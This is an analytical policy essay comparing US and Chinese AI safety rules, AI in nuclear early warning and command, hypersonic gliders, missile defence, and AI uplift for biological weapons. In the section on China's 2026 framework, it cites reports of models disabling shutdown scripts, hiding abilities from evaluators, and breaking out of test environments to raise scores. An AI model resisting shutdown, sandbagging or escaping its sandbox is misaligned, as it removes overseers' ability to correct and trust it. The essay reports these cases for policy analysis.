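| US AI Action Plan (2025) and White House framework (2026) | Federal policy, with voluntary cooperation from companies | Harm to children, intellectual property, cybersecurity |
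| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding on large frontier developers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade control |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Binding on large developers | Catastrophic misuse, loss of control |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding on public services | Political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights, opacity, unreliability |
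| China's Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Binding | AI risk in general |
| China's standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended | 31 risks, in much the same areas as the Interim Measures |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Errors, data leaks, AI agents, robots, cyberattacks, loss of control, interrupted chip supplies |

US federal policy now puts innovation first. Caixin Global describes the Action Plan and related executive orders as attempts to speed up development and limit state regulation. The 2026 framework takes the same approach to child protection and intellectual property. On cybersecurity, the administration officially relies on voluntary cooperation with frontier developers and has avoided the compulsory filing and pre-release approval that China uses. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

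The binding duties on catastrophic risk therefore come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take when a model crosses a threshold. Developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, adopted in December 2025, sets similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

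Both laws leave much of the substance to developers, who write the frameworks they must then obey. A company with a vague framework therefore has less to comply with than one with a precise framework. The laws also concern sudden disasters with dozens of casualties or enormous financial losses. They mostly don't cover discrimination and job losses, which build up one case at a time. Many states do regulate narrower harms, especially from chatbots that children use.

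The state laws may not last. A December 2025 executive order targets state regulation of AI, although generally only Congress can override such laws. If Congress did so without replacing them, US law would impose no general duty to prepare for AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, two of the risks that the Biden order and the leading American companies had stressed most.

**China.** China's binding rules depend first on how many people a service can influence. The Interim Measures require a provider to register its model and pass a security assessment before release if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that a system's rank in the Chinese scheme depends mainly on how much it can shape political discourse.

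California's rules depend instead on whether a developer is large and works on frontier models, so the two approaches could treat the same model differently. An obscure research model with advanced biological capabilities might face fewer checks in China than a popular chatbot without them, at least under these rules.

The GB/T 45654 standard turns the Interim Measures into specific tests. Its 31 risks fall under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies* concludes that Chinese regulation as a whole is aimed mainly at harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophe. The paper calls for new rules on catastrophic risk, so its authors have some interest in finding a gap, but the standard's list of risks supports their conclusion.

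In China, catastrophic AI risks appear mostly in planning documents and guidance. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The amended Cybersecurity Law, adopted that October, refers to monitoring and assessing AI risks and to security oversight. TC260 also issued advice on responding to AI emergencies, which it divides into four levels of severity. None of these documents specifies which dangerous capabilities a company should test for before releasing a model.

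### How China's guidance has moved towards loss of control

TC260's safety framework has gone furthest in naming extreme risks, and has changed quickly. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described its three versions in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The 2024 version concentrated on flaws in AI systems and risks from their use. The 2025 version focused more on wider effects, such as those on employment and ethics. The 2026 version focused more on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

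The 2025 version also covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, even though TC260 had dropped chemical and biological weapons from its draft standard a year earlier. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the new version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's constant attention to information content. The concern about open models is notable because Chinese companies release so many of them.

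TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. In the preface, it warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and that its development might outpace people's ability to foresee and control it.

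This is a change from 2024, when American documents discussed such behaviour far more than Chinese ones did. The claim that Chinese policy ignores loss of control is now out of date. But California and New York require developers to plan for loss of control, while TC260 only recommends measures against it, so the two countries have not swapped places.

Other entries in version 3.0 have no obvious American counterpart. TC260 warns that attacks on models and bad training data can lead to illegal output, in keeping with China's older content rules. Another safety risk it lists is the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials present the same controls as a protection against risk. Simply counting the risks in each country's documents would miss this kind of disagreement.

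How much the framework matters depends on how regulators use it. Wen told CCTV News that it is guidance rather than compulsory law, but that regulators can judge companies against it and companies may earn customers' trust by following it. Its warnings about AI agents could therefore influence companies well before becoming law. The warnings could equally remain general advice while inspectors keep checking content, for which they already have detailed criteria.

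The tests that Chinese authorities choose will be a better guide to their priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that they had begun to build a benchmark for AI models. Its intended targets included data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Both problems affect many users, but a model could do well on tests of either and still disable its own shutdown script.

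## Artificial intelligence in nuclear forces, hypersonic missiles and missile defence

US and Chinese safety rules for AI companies do not cover the two countries' armed forces, where a mistake could start a nuclear war. Debate about AI in nuclear forces often fails to distinguish three uses: ordering a launch; processing warning data and advising commanders; and finding an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines. Each could lead to nuclear use in a different way. The two countries' joint promise on AI in nuclear forces covers only the decision to launch.

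### Ordering a launch

If an AI system could launch nuclear weapons by itself, a faulty sensor, a software error or a hacker could start a war before anyone had time to step in. A government might still want such a system so that it could retaliate if a surprise attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that purpose.

Zhao called AI in nuclear command an overrated risk because American and Chinese policymakers must already be aware of the danger. His argument fits launch orders best, since American policy has required a human "in the loop" since at least 2022. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China is unlikely to maintain an automated retaliation system. They cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used false alarms from 1980 and 1983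 to argue against one. In the best-known alarm of 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. An automated system might not have been able to take that into account.

Some Chinese specialists are more worried than Zhao. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, wants Washington and Beijing to make AI and nuclear weapons a priority, and cites a King's College London study in which AI models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This result is a good reason not to give such models launch authority, but neither government proposes to do so. It is weak evidence about the chance of war, because a simulation's designers set how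 tense each crisis is and its decisions have no real casualties. The result matters more for models that advise commanders, since a bias towards escalation could affect the options they suggest.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

At a meeting in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that it was necessary to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. These are the only commitments on military AI in the long readout, and they take up two sentences.

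The first Chinese summary was shorter still. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* includes both countries' summaries, and the Chinese one has the nuclear sentence but nothing about military AI in general. The Lowy Institute suggests that the sentence's placement at the very end of the main text may reflect Beijing's reluctance. But a day later China's foreign ministry published a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which closely matches the American wording on both points.

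Reaching this agreement took more than a year. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it was harder than it looks because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because agreeing meant breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser and has an interest in presenting the statement as an achievement, but other evidence supports the claim that China was reluctant. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. At a briefing after the meeting, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had refused only weeks earlier to sign a text from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches.

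The promise was arguably also easy to make. Neither country is known to have planned to hand launch decisions to AI, and the United States gave up nothing because the Biden administration had prohibited this in a memo the month before. Sullivan told reporters, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), that there was no imminent risk of a machine taking control. The long-term danger, in his view, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on basically anything in either field. Asked whether Donald Trump would honour the agreement, he said the incoming administration had given no assurances.

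The statement does not define human control, set up inspections or commit the two countries to further talks. A leader who approves a launch within two minutes because a computer reports an attack is still making the decision. American policy is stricter on paper, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as carrying it out.

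Jiang proposes further terms for an agreement. China and the United States would explain to each other what they mean by human control and promise not to attack AI systems within each other's nuclear command, whether by hacking them or corrupting their data. They would also keep nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles, starting in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. This ban would matter because an unmanned submarine may lose contact with its commanders, leaving its software to handle a collision or an attack alone.

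The statement was a real diplomatic gain. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) names it as the only exception to China's unwillingness to advance talks on reducing nuclear risk. But it probably did little to reduce the danger, because it rules out something that neither side wanted to do.

### The three-power declaration of November 2026

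Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It has four short points, on reform of the United Nations, oil supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

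The declaration does not mention AI or repeat the promise of human control, although six months earlier Jiang had urged the American and Chinese leaders to reaffirm it. AI did come up at the meeting. Putin said Russia was ready to cooperate on governing it, and Xi called for ways to communicate in a crisis, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026).

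The omission does not cancel the 2024 statement. Russia had opposed such language before, so it was unlikely to appear in a text that needed Putin's signature. The planned dialogue could still take up AI, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks.

### Warning data and advice to commanders

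The Biden–Xi promise leaves both countries free to use AI in every step before the decision to use nuclear weapons. The most sensitive step is early warning, when officers have minutes to work out whether someone has launched missiles and at whom.

The United States guards against false alarms with a rule called dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that work in different ways must both detect an attack before the country retaliates. Normally these are satellites that detect the heat of a rocket and radars that track the missile in flight. The rule works because the two kinds of sensor rarely give the same false alarm at the same time.

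To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that satellites raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that radars do too, for unrelated reasons. Each will raise a false alarm about every three years, but both will do so on the same day only about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that software merges the two data streams and wrongly reports an attack on one day in 10,000. It raises false alarms only a tenth as often as either sensor, but commanders who rely on it alone will still face one about every 27 years.

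Richter and Tom fear that China is moving in this direction. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese military have published methods for combining data from several sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. This smooths out errors in any one sensor and keeps the system running if one fails, but it can also hide which sensor detected what. If a missile appears to be on its way, officers may trust a combined assessment that is reported with high confidence instead of checking whether the satellites and the radars each detected the attack.

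Chinese writers also seem to worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with missed detections. More recently, the head of a research office in China's missile force won official praise for removing security steps that slowed command and control.

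Korda (2026) is less pessimistic in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. The Pentagon believes Chinese radars can probably confirm alerts from Chinese satellites. If so, Korda writes, China appears to be developing a system similar to the American and Russian ones. Both readings could be right, because China could have two independent sets of sensors and still merge their data before anyone compares the two. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell with high confidence which rule China follows. Their evidence consists largely of academic papers, some almost a decade old, and a published method may never be used in a command centre.

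AI could also advise commanders directly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes Chinese proposals for systems that would screen incoming data, separate real warnings from false ones and suggest possible responses. Supporters hope this would give leaders more time to think. Other Chinese experts point out that there is little good data to train such systems on. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so a model would have to learn from tests and simulations. An enemy could also feed it misleading data, or a third party could plant a faked video of a leader ordering an attack.

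An AI error could lead to war even if the United States and China keep the promise they made in Lima that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a satellite might detect the launch of several conventional missiles. A model trained on simulated attacks might label them as nuclear, and a second model might rank immediate retaliation as the best option. The officers might have no separate radar report to check, and the leader, with only a few minutes to decide, might order a launch.

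This use of AI is therefore more likely than automated launch to be getting too little attention. Zhao's argument that policymakers must be aware of the danger is less reassuring here, because many of them may see AI in early warning mainly as a way to make fewer mistakes. They could be right. There seems to be no public estimate of how often AI would cause false alarms and how often it would prevent them, so the claim that this risk is neglected rests on the gap in the agreement, not on a known level of danger.

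### Launch on warning

The danger from bad warning data depends on how a country responds to a warning. Under a launch-on-warning posture, it can fire its nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before the attack lands. The purpose is to launch missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy, but leaders must act on sensor data before any explosion confirms the attack.

A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China. According to the Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect one within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That leaves China perhaps 25 minutes to confirm the attack, reach its leader, decide, send the order and launch. A missile from a submarine closer to China would leave much less time.

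For decades, China avoided this pressure by keeping its nuclear weapons on low alert and planning to retaliate only after an attack. Zhao (2025) argues in *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* that China may now be building what it needs to respond faster. The Pentagon reports that China has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos for this purpose, and that in December 2024 it launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, as a rapid counterstrike would require. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm that the silos are loaded, though the Pentagon may have other sources.

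Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the three things it needs for a basic launch-on-warning posture: early warning systems, missiles ready to launch at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. But they add that the Chinese military does not appear to have adopted it yet.

Launch on warning would also make AI in early warning more attractive, since software can sort data faster than people can. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see better protection in China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which they argue simplifies nuclear command and eases the time pressure on it. That benefit shrinks if China plans to launch before the first incoming warhead explodes, even if it would still consider the launch retaliation.

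At the 2023 panel, Zhao gave an example of how the posture could lead China to retaliate against an attack aimed at another country. If the United States fired nuclear missiles at North Korea from silos in the northern United States, they would fly over Russia's Far East and then over the edge of northeast China. Pyongyang is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, a distance that a long-range warhead covers in about half a minute. For most of the flight, a Chinese warning system might be unable to tell whether the warheads would land in North Korea or in China.

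If there were only a handful of missiles, Chinese leaders might doubt that they were under attack, because that would be a strange way to start a war against a country with about 600 warheads. Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983. The United States could also warn Beijing or use submarines and bombers, which can approach from other directions. But Chinese leaders might not believe the warning if they were already at war with the United States or expected to be. The Atlantic Council (2025) considers geography one reason why an American conflict with either China or North Korea could spread to both, which is when a misreading is most likely.

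Chinese missiles could create the same problem for the United States. Zhao noted that China seemed interested in long-range missiles with conventional warheads. American officers who saw one coming could not be sure it was conventional, and the United States can already launch on warning.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Using AI to search for nuclear forces could be dangerous even if the AI never made an error. Countries hide some of their missiles on trucks and submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. If AI could find these in satellite images or sonar recordings, a country that feared losing its weapons might disperse them, put them on higher alert or fire them early in a crisis.

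The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts take this possibility seriously. China has six submarines that carry nuclear missiles, while the United States has 14, and a Chinese expert regards all six as inferior to those of other nuclear powers. Cheap underwater drones could wait in the narrow waters that submarines must pass through and then follow them. Swarms of aerial drones might break through Chinese defences and attack missile launchers, command posts or warning radars.

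Other Chinese experts are sceptical. They argue that no navy could deploy enough drones to cover a large ocean, and that small conventional warheads do little damage to reinforced silos. Mountains and caves also protect mobile launchers. An attacker would need to know where almost every launcher was at the same moment, and an hour-old image may show a launcher that has since moved.

These doubts support Drexel's view in 2023 that the threat had so far been overrated. Zhao could not rate it because it was so little discussed, although the Chinese writings show that specialists had begun to debate it. AI and the sensors that supply it with data have improved a great deal since then. The Pentagon counts more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of surveillance and reports that China is investing in automated detection and tracking from orbit. This does not show that either country can reliably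 track the other's hidden forces, but any such ability would be secret, so low public concern is poor evidence that the danger is small.

### Hypersonic gliders

Hypersonic means faster than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have flown much faster than that since the 1950s, and the newer weapons differ from them in flight path rather than speed. A ballistic warhead follows a high arc through space that radar can use to predict its target. A hypersonic glider starts on a similar rocket, but then descends into the upper atmosphere and glides, turning as it goes. China's DF-17 missile carries one, and the American Dark Eagle debuted in Australia in 2025, "with China in mind" according to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2025).

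A simple flight model shows why many specialists doubt that gliders are revolutionary. Engineers have long estimated how far a glider can travel with the following formula:

R = (L/D) × (r/2) × ln[(1 − v₂²/V²) ÷ (1 − v₁²/V²)]

Here R is the distance, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, r is the glider's distance from the centre of the Earth, v₁ and v₂ are its speeds at the start and end of the glide, and V is the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 7.9 kilometres per second. A plausible L/D for such a glider is 2.5. If it slows from 6 to 2 kilometres per second at a height of about 50 kilometres, it travels about 6,400 kilometres, roughly the distance from Beijing to Anchorage, in 25 minutes. A ballistic warhead on its minimum-energy path covers that distance in about 24 minutes and re-enters the atmosphere at more than 6 kilometres per second. The glider is therefore no faster overall,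 and it arrives more slowly because air resistance has removed two-thirds of its speed, while sharp turns would slow it further.

Gliders do shorten the warning from ground radar. Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so a radar near the target would pick up this glider about 800 kilometres away, about five minutes before it arrived. The radar would detect the ballistic warhead more than 12 minutes before impact, because the warhead climbs above 1,100 kilometres. Satellites would still detect the heat of both launches. A glider therefore delays the radar's confirmation of an attack more than it delays the first alert, which makes the American rule of two independent sensors harder to apply in time.

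As Zhao argued, the public may overrate hypersonic missiles as a revolution in warfare. They add little to China's ability to strike American territory, because China could already overwhelm American defences with ballistic missiles. They matter more against ships and bases in the western Pacific, where defences have a better chance of stopping ballistic missiles that fly a predictable path.

Zhao also thought that many policy experts underrate the danger of escalation. This danger arises because, while a glider can still turn, the defender cannot tell whether it is heading for an airfield or a nuclear command post nearby. The defender may not even know which country is the target or what kind of warhead the glider carries. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who raised the same uncertainty about the warhead of an older weapon, the Tomahawk cruise missile, and warned that it might push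 countries to consider using nuclear weapons first.

A North Korean missile test in January 2022 showed how uncertain warning data can be in the first minutes after a launch. North Korea described the missile as hypersonic. CNN's *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* reported that early American readings suggested it might be able to reach the Aleutian Islands or California, and that the command that defends North America briefly acted as if it could. The missile came down in the sea off Korea. Better data corrected the mistake in time, but this was a single missile in peacetime. Several at once during a war would be harder to interpret, and a country that launches on warning has less time to wait for better data.

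### Missile defence

The main American defence against long-range missiles is a system of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which try to hit warheads in space. The United States built it to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Roughly four in ten of its intercept tests up to 2023 failed, and an enemy could use decoys that look like warheads to the system's sensors. Other American systems, such as Patriot, protect smaller areas, mostly from shorter-range missiles.

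Even Chinese military engineers do not expect the American missile defence system to stop a large attack. A team from the Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering simulated a North Korean missile launch against the central United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese simulation finds North Korean intercontinental ballistic missile could hit central US*. The researchers concluded that more than 40 warheads could overwhelm the defence, as Asia Business Daily reported, and China has many times that number.

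In a November 2025 white paper, Beijing nevertheless accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence, and counted this among the "severe threats" to stability, the Arms Control Association reports. The argument is that a weak defence becomes useful to a country that strikes first, because the defence then has to stop only the opponent's surviving missiles.

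Suppose, using invented numbers for the attack, that China has 300 warheads that can reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 90% of them, leaving 30. If American commanders fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11, and at least 19 warheads get through. But if AI helps the United States find more launchers and the strike destroys 97%, only nine warheads remain and the defence can engage all of them. Missile defence and the search for hidden missiles are therefore more threatening together than separately.

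The example also supports Zhao's view that countries exaggerate the effect of missile defence on strategic stability. No American president could count on destroying 97% of China's missiles, on every interceptor salvo working, or on China failing to launch first. A single warhead that got through could kill hundreds of thousands of people. China can also restore its margin by building more missiles, usually for less than the United States would spend to stop them.

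The current American programme is more ambitious. In January 2025, Trump ordered work on a shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. It is meant to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles shortly after launch, before they can release warheads or decoys. Jiang fears that SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites could one day carry interceptors, lasers or jammers, and that jamming would be particularly dangerous in a crisis because it is hard to trace.

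Such a shield would be very expensive because each interceptor can reach only a small area in the few minutes that a missile's engines burn. An interceptor that has two minutes to reach a missile and flies at 5 kilometres per second must start within 600 kilometres of it. A circle of that radius covers about 0.2% of the Earth's surface, so the United States would need some 450 evenly spread interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of any given launch site. To stop 100 missiles fired together from one place, it would need about 45,000. Better orbits would reduce the number, but China could respond by adding silos.

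The strongest argument against Zhao's rating is that missile defence can be destabilising even if it never works well. China has to plan for what Golden Dome might become in 20 years, and it is already responding. According to the Arms Control Association, China promises in its white paper to improve missile penetration, early warning and rapid response. Better penetration would help Chinese missiles get past American defences, and a country needs early warning and rapid response for launch on warning.

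The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, up from the low 600s in 2024. International experts are divided over the motives for this build-up (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), so it is hard to say how much of it is a response to missile defence. If missile defence is a major motive, American officials who judge Golden Dome only by how many warheads it could stop will overlook its most dangerous effect, which is to give Chinese leaders another reason to launch before they are sure they are under attack.

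## Biological weapons and laboratory accidents

Governments can count each other's missile silos in satellite images, but a laboratory developing a biological weapon may look just like one developing a vaccine. They therefore know less about each other's biological research than about each other's missiles, which makes it easier to suspect a secret weapons program.

Debates about biological risk often mix up three dangers. A government could secretly develop biological weapons, in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. A terrorist group or a lone attacker could try to make such weapons with help from an AI model. A laboratory or factory could also release a dangerous microbe by accident. These dangers call for different precautions. For example, an AI model that refuses dangerous questions might stop an attacker, but it would not prevent an accidental release from a factory that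 uses out-of-date disinfectant.

### What AI could make easier

An attacker would have to plan the work, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. AI helps most with the planning, because a model can summarise research, explain unfamiliar methods and suggest why an experiment failed. It cannot supply controlled materials, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice.

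Past attacks suggest that this skill matters. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently killed nobody. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them.

Research on AI shows a similar difference between planning and laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review found mixed evidence that AI helps with work in a physical laboratory. It also notes that AI may help experts in neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory skills and lack only some specialist knowledge.

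The need for laboratory skill may not protect people for long. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or outperformed human experts on tests that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, a model also wrote and ran instructions that led a laboratory robot to assemble DNA successfully. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

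### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

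For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. The AI companies' filters for dangerous questions were off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI made no significant difference to this main result, though it seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. An analysis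 added after the trial estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, belief in AI's usefulness fell among participants who had access to AI and rose among those who didn't.

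Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk because of the result.

### Why the result does not settle the matter

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, which could matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the same help.

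The models were also much weaker than today's. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and proposes similar trials every six months.

A reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the age of the models made a difference. It looked at a planning step that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Many failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore have started with bad advice.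 Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

This makes a larger effect in a new trial more likely, but not certain, because some of the people who got bad advice might have failed in the lab anyway. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and the 2001 letters suggest that such a person is a more realistic attacker. But the trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. According to the METR article, nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

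### What AI companies concluded in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. These judgements are compatible with the 2025 trial, because the models are newer and the company applies its safeguards without waiting for proof that a novice can succeed.

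In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's evidence from exercises that gave teams using the model 16 hours to produce a technical plan. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or important.

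Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, makes the related criticism that most of Anthropic's case rests on exercises with people, in which the model failed to supply good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. Such exercises are slow, and their results depend on how skilfully the participants use the model.

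According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the public version of the model, Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on biology and offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted. These protections do not cover other companies' models.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by another American company that compared how much Reflection's Beam model and China's Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the trial only weakly supports this because it had few participants and one result was far from the others.

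In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models and governments required screening of synthetic DNA orders. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, most of which these safeguards would prevent. On this independent estimate, the effort that American AI companies put into this risk does not look excessive. However, the experts answered before the novice trial and might now give lower estimates.

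### How much attention each country gives to AI-assisted biology

American attention to biological risks comes mainly from companies and from state laws in California and New York. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the lack of any federal requirement to test models for these risks the "more serious bad news" (quoted in Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The White House's June 2026 order on testing advanced models focuses on cybersecurity instead (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, 2026).

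China, too, named the danger in TC260's 2025 safety framework, a year after the committee dropped it from a draft standard. In September 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people will use AI to make biological weapons. In the full reply, published in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to prevent abuse and loss of control and pointed to the new version of the framework, but did not mention biology.

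Some Chinese developers go further. GCSP reports that the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, worked with the safety organisation Concordia on a framework that requires testing models for extreme risks before release. In 2025, the lab said it could not rule out that most of the models it tested had passed an early-warning line for biological and chemical risk. But the framework does not bind the companies that release China's most popular models, and the national benchmark that Chen described in July was aimed at data leaks and hallucinations.

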